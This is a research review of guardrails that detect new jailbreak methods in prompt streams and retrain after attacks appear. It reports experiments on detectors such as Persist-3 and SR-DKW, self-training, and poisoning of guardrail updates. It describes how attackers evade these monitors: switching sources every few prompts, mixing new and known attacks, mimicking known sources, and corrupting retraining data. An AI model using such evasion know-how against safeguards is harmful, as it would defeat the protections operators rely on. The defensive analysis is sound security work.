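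Weak evidence can add up in SR-DKW. Suppose the best-matching source has a p-value of 0.15 for every new prompt, the margin is also 0.15, and λ is 1. The total is multiplied by 1.4 at each step and, starting from zero, passes the threshold of 68.69 at the ninth prompt. In Persist-3, a p-value of 0.15 gives evidence of 1.90, so the average never reaches its threshold.

The main experiments covered four language models, two collections of harmful requests and eleven attack methods. In each of 330 configurations, the researchers left one method out of all training and calibration data and used it as the unseen source. The long streams had 1,000 prompts with a switch halfway through, and the short ones had 80. The researchers calibrated both detectors separately for each length, which raised Persist-3's threshold to 2.556 for the long streams.

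| | Persist-3, long | SR-DKW, long | Persist-3, short | SR-DKW, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate, one known source | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.013 |
| False-alarm rate, known-to-known switch | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.035 | 0.022 |
| Unseen sources detected | 0.458 | 0.648 | 0.466 | 0.693 |
| Mean delay when detected (prompts) | – | – | 8.9 | 12.2 |

Neither detector raised a false alarm in any of the 1,835 long streams from a single known source. SR-DKW detected more new sources, so it is the better detector in this test. The size of its lead is uncertain, because the 95% intervals are wide (0.335 to 0.627 for Persist-3 and 0.490 to 0.793 for SR-DKW) and the researchers give none for the difference.

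Memory seems to be the main reason for SR-DKW's lead. When the researchers limited SR-DKW to the last 10 prompts, its detection rate fell from 0.648 to 0.377, below Persist-3's.

Persist-3 was faster when it did detect a switch, but partly because it missed the difficult cases, which would have taken longest. Qian and colleagues designed this experiment after seeing earlier results on unseen sources. When they repeated the short test with a new random split of the same prompts, Persist-3 detected 41.4% of the switches and raised 10 false alarms in 2,425 streams from one source. The result holds up reasonably well, but a repeat on the same prompts isn't an independent confirmation.

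A detector with a longer memory is also harder to calibrate. In another test, the researchers set the thresholds on short streams and then ran the detectors on longer streams with no switch. By 1,000 prompts, Persist-3 had raised a false alarm in 1.0% of the streams and SR-DKW in 14.8%. If false alarms arrive at a steady rate, that is roughly one per 100,000 prompts for Persist-3 and one per 6,000 for SR-DKW. An operator who chooses SR-DKW should calibrate it on streams about as long as those it will monitor.

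### What determines whether a new source is caught

A new source is easier to detect the farther it is from the closest known source. Qian and colleagues measured this distance as the gap between the threshold and the mean evidence against the closest known source. Across the eleven methods, the gap had a correlation of 0.98 with the detection rate. They calculated both from the same p-values of the same test prompts, so the correlation mainly confirms that the detector works as designed.

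They also prove a lower limit on the probability that Persist-3 is in a state of alarm once 12 prompts from the new source have arrived:

probability ≥ 1 − 3K × exp(−2WΔ² ÷ b²)

K is the number of known sources, W is the window length, Δ is the gap, and b is the highest possible evidence against a source. The probability approaches 1 quickly as the window grows. But with a window of 10 prompts, eight known sources, 130 calibration prompts for each source and a mean evidence of 4, the right-hand side is negative, so the formula guarantees nothing. A 95% guarantee would require a window of 29 prompts.

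The limit on false alarms is similarly loose. For the same example, it allows up to a 17% chance of a false alarm at any given moment, whereas the experiments found hardly any false alarms. The experiments therefore support Persist-3 much more strongly than the proofs do.

However long its memory, a detector based on p-values cannot distinguish a new source from a known one that produces the same distribution of p-values. This is an extreme case of the loss of information that Bhattacharyya and Ramdas describe. Keeping more of each prompt's representation helps up to a point. Persist-3 detected 35% of the switches with 8 numbers per prompt and 47% with 32, but did no better with 64.

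### Escalating every prompt after an alarm

An alarm doesn't identify which prompts are dangerous. In the proposed system, the guardrail keeps screening each prompt. After an alarm, the system also escalates every later prompt in the stream, for example to a stricter review.

Qian and colleagues tested this by replaying recorded attacks on one language model, Llama-2-7B-chat. The streams contained 1,729 jailbreaks that had originally succeeded, counting repeats. The table shows the share of these that two existing guardrails, MTK and Prompt Guard 2, intercepted alone and with each monitor.

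| Guardrail | Alone | With Persist-3 | With SR-DKW |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 39.7% | 47.1% | 49.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 30.4% | 37.4% | 40.0% |

The gains are 7 to 10 percentage points, assuming that the stricter review always stops the harmful answer and that the attacker carries on as before.

Streams with an unseen source had 8 to 16 additional escalations per 100 prompts. Reviewers would have to handle 13 to 19 of these escalations to stop one attack that would otherwise have succeeded.

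It is unclear whether the monitors choose the right prompts to escalate. Qian and colleagues point out that adding any trigger to a guardrail can raise the number of attacks it intercepts but not lower it, so the gain alone doesn't show that their trigger selects prompts well. They also tried a similar trigger based on the guardrail's own risk scores. It intercepted no additional attacks, but they had calibrated it more strictly.

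MTK missed 1,047 of the successful attacks. If it intervened on 62% of all prompts, as it did on streams of known attacks, it let through about 11,000 of the 29,200 prompts in the test. Escalating some of those at random would stop roughly 9 or 10 successful attacks per 100 prompts escalated, compared with 7.3 for Persist-3 and 7.7 for SR-DKW. For Prompt Guard 2, the same estimate gives about 6 for random escalation, compared with 5.3 for Persist-3 and 5.8 for SR-DKW.

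By this estimate, the extra protection comes from reviewing more prompts rather than from choosing them well. That is plausible because the monitors flag unfamiliar prompts, and many unfamiliar jailbreaks fail anyway. The alarm could still be useful as a signal to collect examples from the new source and update the guardrail.

Lasting escalation is also a greater burden in live use than in the replay, where each stream ended after 80 prompts. At one false alarm per 100,000 prompts, a service that receives 10,000 attack prompts a day would start escalating everything after about ten days on average, even if no new source appeared, and would continue until someone restored normal operation. An escalation that expires after a fixed number of prompts would limit this burden, but the attacker could wait for it to end.

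### Attackers who switch within the window

Persist-3 needs 12 prompts from the same source for a clean decision, so an attacker who switches more often than that always leaves it with a mixture of sources. The researchers tested several dwell times, meaning the number of prompts between switches, on streams of 328 prompts. Some streams contained only unseen attacks, while others alternated between unseen and known ones.

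| Dwell time | Unseen only: segments with an alarm | Unseen only: streams with an alarm | Alternating: unseen segments with an alarm | Alternating: streams with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 prompts | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| 12 prompts | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| 24 prompts | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.65 |

Alternating between new and known attacks every three prompts was by far the best way to hide an individual segment. The known prompts fit a known source well, which pulls the average down. With the numbers from the worked example, the average would peak not at 4 but at 2.8, which is still enough for an alarm. But if the new prompts had a mean evidence of 3.5, the average would never stay above the threshold for more than two prompts in a row, ignoring random variation. Persist-3 would then miss an attack that it would catch without the known prompts.

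The share of streams with at least one alarm matters more if a single alarm leads to lasting escalation. This share was 0.61 with three-prompt segments, only slightly lower than with longer ones. Fast switching therefore reduced the number of alarms per stream much more than the chance that a stream had any alarm.

But that 0.61 probably overstates how well Persist-3 recognises new attacks, because rapid switching among known sources also causes false alarms. When the attacker used only known sources, Persist-3 raised an alarm in 61% of streams that switched source every five prompts, 21% of those that switched every 12 and 2.7% of those that switched every 40.

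### Related prompts and shared calibration data

The calculations so far assume that prompts from one source are independent. They nearly were in the experiments, because the researchers drew them at random from a pool. But real attackers who automate their search often send many variants of the same prompt, each based on the last.

If every prompt arrived in five nearly identical versions, a window of 10 could contain only two independent prompts. The chance that the average against the true source crosses 2.386 would then be about 1 in 20 instead of 1 in 2,100. Requiring three crossings would help less than usual, because consecutive windows overlap and the repeated prompts keep the average high. A defender could remove near-duplicates before calculating the average, or calibrate the threshold on recordings of real attack sessions in their original order.

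The p-values also depend on each other because they share the same calibration prompts. If those prompts happen to lie unusually close to the source's centre, every later p-value for that source will be too low. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* shows that this invalidates Fisher's test, a standard way to combine p-values by adding their logarithms. Persist-3's average is the same sum divided by 10, so its threshold can't come from the usual statistical tables. Calibrating the threshold on validation streams is the right response, but its reliability depends on how realistic those streams are. SR-DKW's safety margin deals with the same problem more directly but weakens the evidence for real switches.

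### Streams with many users

A chatbot serves many people at once, but Persist-3 is designed for a stream of attack prompts from one source at a time. If one prompt in ten came from a new source and the rest from one known source, the average in the worked example would stay at about 1.3, and Persist-3 would miss the new source indefinitely. An even mixture of two very different known sources could cause frequent false alarms.

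A more basic difficulty is that none of the experiments included legitimate prompts. A question about cooking doesn't come from a known attack source either, so Persist-3 might well treat it as evidence of a new one. A filter therefore has to pick out the attack prompts first. If the guardrail is that filter, the new attacks it misses, which matter most, never reach Persist-3.

Operators can avoid part of the problem by keeping a separate stream for each account. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes such stateful defences, which consider a user's past queries together and block the user if the evidence points to misuse. An account with several known attacks in its history would be a sensible candidate for Persist-3. But attackers can change accounts, which leaves each stream with little history.

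A defender can also combine evidence from different accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that groups similar requests from all users as they arrive. When enough weak signs of misuse accumulate in a group, a language model reviews that group's requests together. In simulated traffic, the monitor caught attacks spread over many accounts about 30% earlier than a standard monitor, with almost no extra delay for about 99% of requests. Its advantage shrank as legitimate traffic grew very large.

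This monitor looks for misuse, not new methods, so it doesn't replace Persist-3. Its groups might be more suitable streams than single accounts, because they would bring together similar prompts from an attacker who uses many accounts. But the grouping could also separate prompts that use the same attack method on different topics, so using it with Persist-3 would need testing.

### Attackers who respond to the detector

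Qian and colleagues exclude a fully adaptive attacker, who can observe the detector's state and time each switch to keep the evidence low. The dwell-time tests follow a fixed schedule, so they probably underestimate how well such an attacker could do.

An attacker may not need to see the detector's state, because a new method that resembles a known source closely enough avoids detection without any switching. For malware, Yang, Lie and Papernot found that fooling a classifier and a drift monitor at the same time was harder than fooling the classifier alone, and something similar may hold for jailbreaks. But resembling a known attack seems to hinder an attacker little here, since the two guardrails missed at least 60% of the successful attacks in the replay.

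As with Predict-Detect, attackers could set off the alarm on purpose. If many users share a stream, a single alarm subjects all of them to the stricter review. Monitoring each account separately limits that review to the attacker's own account.

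## Retraining a jailbreak detector after new attacks appear

When a monitor such as Persist-3, the detector by Qian and colleagues, raises an alarm, a new kind of jailbreak has probably arrived. Someone then has to retrain the guardrail that missed it, using labelled examples of the new attack. Labelled jailbreaks are harder to get than labelled traffic in a flood, where a filter that relearns every minute can start by treating the whole surge as hostile. A chatbot's operator has a few jailbreaks scattered among many ordinary requests.

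Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, tested whether a detector can supply most of its own labels.

### Ten months of jailbreaks in order

Most collections of jailbreaks have no dates, so they can't show how a detector's performance changes over time. Piet and colleagues assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary requests dating from February to December 2023, in date order. The ordinary requests come from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. About 900 of the jailbreaks come from online forums and prompt-sharing sites, and the researchers checked and relabelled these themselves.

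The other 3,000 jailbreaks are partly simulated. They come from 76 templates, reusable texts with a gap for the harmful request, on JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them. For each day, the researchers drew ten templates at random. On average, half the draws favoured the templates with the most votes, to imitate novices who use well-known jailbreaks. The rest favoured the templates gaining votes fastest, to imitate people who follow the latest attacks. The researchers put a different harmful request in each copy so that a detector couldn't do well by memorising the requests.

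Each template appears about 40 times on average, and older templates are usually still in use when a new one appears. The data therefore contain mostly gradual drift and few abrupt switches.

The researchers trained a small language model with three billion parameters as a detector on the first month of data, then left it unchanged. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. That increase is mild compared with the results of the Friday and Wednesday tests, in which intrusion detectors missed more than 90% of the attacks on a new day.

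### Retraining on the detector's own labels

Their remedy, self-training, works as follows:

1. The detector trains on the first month of prompts, which have correct labels.
2. It classifies the next week's prompts.
3. Those classifications go into the training set as if they were correct labels.
4. The detector trains again on everything collected so far, then classifies the following week's prompts.

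The researchers compared this with retraining on correct labels for every prompt, which would be far too expensive in practice. The table shows the share of jailbreaks each detector missed over the whole test period.

| Detector | Missed at a false-positive rate of 1% | Missed at a false-positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Retrained weekly, correct labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
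| Retrained weekly, own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |

At the lower false-positive rate, self-training reduced missed jailbreaks from roughly 150 to 10, out of about 3,500 that arrived after the first month. In the final month, detectors retrained weekly or monthly each missed 0.3% of jailbreaks, while the one that was never retrained missed 5.5%.

Self-training works when the current detector already catches most copies of a new attack. If it catches 90% of them, those copies enter the training set with the right label, and the next round of training can correct many of the remaining mistakes. If it catches only 10%, the other 90% enter the training set labeled as legitimate requests, and retraining teaches the detector to accept the attack. Gradual drift usually resembles the 90% case, while a known-to-unknown switch can easily resemble the 10% case.

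### How easily self-training fails

The same method did much worse when the detector started with one week of correct labels instead of a month. The next table shows the share of jailbreaks missed at a false-positive rate of 0.3%.

| Retraining interval | Own labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Every week | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Every month | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| Every two months | 4.5% | 0.4% |

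Weekly self-training still helped, but monthly self-training made almost no difference. At a false-positive rate of 1%, however, all three self-trained detectors missed more jailbreaks than the one that was never retrained (2.5% to 3.7%, compared with 2.0%). The researchers ran these tests only once, so the small differences may be noise, but the gap between the two kinds of label is too large and consistent to be noise.

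Smaller models had the same problem. At a false-positive rate of 1%, TinyLlama, about a third of the size, missed 6.5% of jailbreaks without retraining and 5.4% with self-training. When retrained with correct labels, it missed only 0.3%, so it was large enough to learn the new attacks but needed correct labels to do so.

Training on fewer examples to save money also made the detector slightly worse. When it retrained only on the half of the prompts it was least certain about, it missed 2.2% of jailbreaks, slightly more than with no retraining. Uncertain prompts are worth giving to a human analyst, who can supply the right answer, but in self-training the detector labels them itself, and those labels are the most likely to be wrong.

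The high share of jailbreaks in the data, about 17%, probably makes self-training look safer than it would be in live use. At that share, if a detector has a recall of 0.958 and a false-positive rate of 0.001, about 0.5% of the prompts it adds to the training set as jailbreaks are harmless. If only one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, about half would be harmless. Each retraining could then make the detector more likely to flag ordinary users' requests.

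### Testing what a prompt does

For completely new attacks, Piet and colleagues developed a separate monitor that looks at a prompt's effect instead of its wording:

1. A moderation tool checks the chatbot's answer. The monitor continues only if the answer is harmful.
2. A language model separates the harmful request from the text around it.
3. The monitor combines the surrounding text with ten other harmful requests, each for a different kind of harm, and sends them to a small language model.
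4. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the monitor reports a jailbreak.

A chatbot sometimes answers a harmful request without any jailbreak. Steps 3 and 4 are meant to exclude these cases, because a text that gets a chatbot to answer five unrelated kinds of harmful request is probably a reusable attack.

The researchers tested the monitor on two automated attack methods, AutoDAN and GCG, that don't appear in the ten months of data. The monitor caught 51% of the AutoDAN attacks that produced harmful answers and 79% of the GCG ones, while the self-trained detector caught 10% and 14%. The 2,800 test prompts came from only 56 distinct attack texts, so the percentages are less certain than they would be if each prompt used a different text.

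At those detection rates, self-training couldn't have handled a sudden switch to GCG. The detector would have labelled about 86% of the successful attacks as legitimate and then trained on those labels.

The monitor did worse than the detector on the attacks from 2023. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful answers. Piet and colleagues suggest that analysts could use the monitor's reports to find new attacks and add them to the detector's training set. They didn't test this whole process, so the study doesn't show how quickly the detector would recover from GCG or AutoDAN.

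The monitor has to wait for the chatbot's answer, so the user may already have received the answer by the time the monitor checks it. It also tests suspicious text on a small stand-in model, so an attack that works on the main chatbot but fails on the stand-in would go unreported.

### Recovery from a single example

An earlier paper, *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), starts with a few confirmed examples of a new attack, which is the point where the monitor stops. It argues that developers should learn to block each new kind of jailbreak soon after it appears, instead of hoping for a guardrail that resists them all.

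One example is too little to train on, so the researchers use a language model to write more. They give the model one successful jailbreak and ask for new prompts that use the same strategy for other harmful requests, a step they call proliferation. The model makes 1,000 attempts per strategy. The researchers then train the guardrail on these variants and an equal number of ordinary requests, and recalibrate its threshold so that the system refuses about as many requests as before.

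The researchers tested six jailbreak strategies on three chatbots. Given one example of each strategy, the retrained guardrail reduced the success rate of new attacks of the same kind by 99.6%. For altered versions of each strategy, such as the same trick with a different text encoding, the success rate fell by 93.6%.

Peng and colleagues repeated the test with 5 and 25 examples per strategy. More examples generally made attacks less successful, but the first example had already brought most of the benefit, cutting the success rate to 0.4% of its original level for the same attacks and 6.4% for the altered ones.

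The variants contributed a lot to this result. When the guardrail was trained on one example without variants, attacks of both kinds still succeeded 12% of the time on average, compared with about 1.3% with the full set. Its training data repeated that one example, so the improvement came from the data's variety, not its size. Using the strongest available model to write the variants instead of the weakest cut the attack success rate by about 40%, although the improvement wasn't steady across models. Some variants no longer followed the original attack, but this evidently did little harm.

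Refusals of ordinary requests rose only slightly, but the test favoured the retrained guardrail. The ordinary requests in both training and testing came from WildChat, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the original guardrail had probably never trained on that collection. The increase may have been small partly because the retrained guardrail was familiar with WildChat, so an operator should also check false positives on other traffic.

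Like the recovery rounds in Diff-DDoS, the experiment measures how well a detector relearns once someone supplies the right examples. The guardrail also learned all six strategies at once, so the test doesn't show what happens when they arrive one after another.

### Updating a guardrail in production

Guardrails that update regularly are still unusual. *DARWIN* (2026), which develops an attacker and a guardrail together, describes the best-known guard models, including Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, as static after deployment. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) proposes a less demanding alternative to retraining. It keeps collections of known jailbreaks and summaries of attack research, and refreshes them at an interval the operator chooses, such as weekly or monthly. This can only help with attacks that someone has published.

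The most detailed account of updating a deployed guardrail comes from Sangfor, a Chinese security company. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's earlier process. Security staff found a new attack, analysts examined it, annotators labelled fresh data, and engineers retrained and released the model. Each threat took between a few days and two weeks, and the team could handle three or four a month.

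In the new system, staff confirm a threat and provide at least 30 examples. Language models then generate about 4,000 training samples, half of them harmless. For a new harmful topic such as gambling, the harmless samples cover the same topic, for instance by discouraging gambling, so that the guardrail doesn't learn to block the whole topic. Automated checks send back samples that don't match their labels. The system also adjusts the mix of samples to correct the current guardrail's most common kind of mistake.

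An update takes 16 to 24 hours and about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. In the two months between April 2026 and the time of writing, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over. These are the company's own results, and several of the researchers worked there, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

Recovery has six steps, and the three studies cover different parts of it:

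| Step | Peng and colleagues | Piet and colleagues | Ming and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining a first example | Assumed | Detection of two new attacks measured, but not the delay | Staff find new jailbreak techniques |
| Labelling | Assumed to happen after the answer | Effect of self-labelling measured | Staff confirm the threat, software checks the samples |
| Generating variants | Effect measured | Not used | Part of the 16–24 hours |
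| Training | Effect measured, but not the time | Effect measured at several intervals | Part of the 16–24 hours |
| Checking false positives | Measured on WildChat | Rate held constant for comparisons | Harmless look-alikes in training, general tests afterwards |
| Rollout | Assumed | Assumed to be immediate | Apparently part of the 16–24 hours |

The first step, finding new attacks, is the least automated. Sangfor's staff collect new jailbreak techniques from customers, internal tests, research papers and security forums, because Ming and colleagues consider automatic detection of these techniques unreliable. The system can, however, search for new harmful topics automatically by flagging conversations that are far from the training data and grouping them. It sends any group of at least 30 to the staff.

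A developer can also pay people to find the first example of a new attack. *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, a post by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, mentions a bug bounty in which participants found one universal jailbreak, a strategy that works for many harmful requests. A bounty helps only if an honest participant finds the attack before someone who intends to use it does.

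A delay in finding the first example of a new attack can let through more jailbreaks than a slow update. In a hypothetical case, attackers send 1,000 jailbreaks a day from a new source, and the guardrail catches 14% of them, as the self-trained detector did with GCG, so 860 get through each day. About 720 get through during an update that takes 20 hours, and about 6,000 during one that takes a week. If nobody notices the attack for two weeks, another 12,000 get through before either update begins.

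Faster updates can't help if a single answer does the damage. Peng and colleagues accept this and recommend their approach mainly for misuse where each failure does limited harm or the attacker needs many answers.

### When an old attack returns

Like DriftXpert, a detector that learns new attacks can lose recall on old ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Training changes the same weights that stored the earlier knowledge, and if the new data contain no old attacks, nothing in the training penalises forgetting them.

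Knapińska and Furdek (2026), in *Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection*, measured the effect with data from attacks on a laboratory optical fibre network. The six attacks were weak and strong versions of three methods, including jamming signals and rapidly squeezing the fibre to cause transmission errors.

The researchers sent the six attacks to a detector one after another, then repeated the sequence. Each attack lasted 200 batches of 100 measurements. One detector trained only at the start, while another updated itself after every batch. They repeated the experiment with the attacks in 100 different orders.

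The static detector recognised the attack from its training data when it came back, but it never learned the other five. The updating detector learned all six, and its accuracy fell less with each new one, presumably because the attacks have something in common. But its accuracy dropped again when the old attacks returned. Reversing the order of the second sequence made almost no difference, except that accuracy didn't drop when the same attack continued.

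The study's remedy is to store old attack data. If accuracy on the latest batch falls below 90%, the system replaces some of the batch's normal measurements with stored attacks until the two are equally common, and then updates the detector. With this change, accuracy returned to its average level 13.5 batches sooner. If one measurement arrived per minute, as in the original recordings, that would save more than 22 hours.

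The paper highlights a 37% reduction in recovery time, which comes from combining stored data with a larger neural network. It also reports a 110% fall in the spread of its results, which is impossible, so the speed figures are more useful.

The method starts only after accuracy has fallen, so it shortens the time a returning attack can do damage but doesn't prevent the first misses. It also needs correct labels for the latest batch. Knapińska and Furdek assume the network operator can add these afterwards, which is a strong assumption when nobody has noticed the attack.

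*Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) describes three kinds of remedy for forgetting: storing old examples, penalising changes to weights that matter for earlier attacks, and adding new parts to the model for new attacks. DriftXpert uses a related form of the weight penalty. Stronger protection reduces forgetting but makes the detector slower to learn.

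For jailbreaks, mixing old examples into every update seems the best starting point, because prompts take up little storage. The self-trained detector already does this by training on all the prompts it has received. Its training set grows every week, though, and Piet and colleagues expect the cost to become a problem over several years. A defender could instead keep a fixed number of examples of each known attack and retrain on those and the new ones. The defender should also test recall on each known attack separately before each release.

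### Corrupted updates

Self-training can corrupt a detector even if no attacker tries to, because the detector learns from its own wrong labels. Correct labels for a few well-chosen prompts would limit this. Random checks would find few jailbreaks, so it would make more sense for people to check prompts that the monitor flags but the detector accepts, and a sample of those the detector has newly started to block.

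Deliberate corruption is harder to rule out, because anyone who sends a jailbreak can influence a guardrail that learns from jailbreaks. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that when attacker-influenced examples made up 1% of the training data in the Rapid Response framework, the updated classifier could block up to 100% of a chosen type of harmless request or miss up to 96% of the harmful prompts in a test. *Catastrophic Learning* (2026) adds that tampering with the data for a single update can both stop a model from learning the new material and make it forget the old.

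Drift detectors don't solve this problem, because a corrupted example can look like an ordinary new one. In *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, Yudin, Reddy and colleagues tried to distinguish the two in network traffic and Android apps. They looked for inputs with a hidden trigger, a pattern that a corrupted detector has learned to treat as a sign of legitimacy. Their method adds increasing amounts of random noise to an input and measures how much the detector's output changes. Noise should disable a trigger, which should change the output more sharply than adding noise to an input that is merely new.

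The early results were promising, but in the tests, the detector had already learned the trigger. A clean detector has not learned to react to it, so the method may not stop the first corrupted update.

To guard against a corrupted update, the defender can limit how many training examples come from one account or one original attack, and can test the new version before rollout on trusted prompts that no outsider supplied. The defender needs separate test results for each topic, because an update that blocked every question on a topic making up 0.5% of ordinary traffic would raise the overall false-positive rate by only half a percentage point.

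The new attack continues while these checks are run. One compromise is to release the new version early, keep the old one running beside it, and block any prompt that either version flags. Attacks that the old version caught then stay blocked even if the new one has forgotten them or learned to let them through. The operator must pay to run two models and accept the false positives of both, so this works best as a temporary measure until the new version passes its tests.
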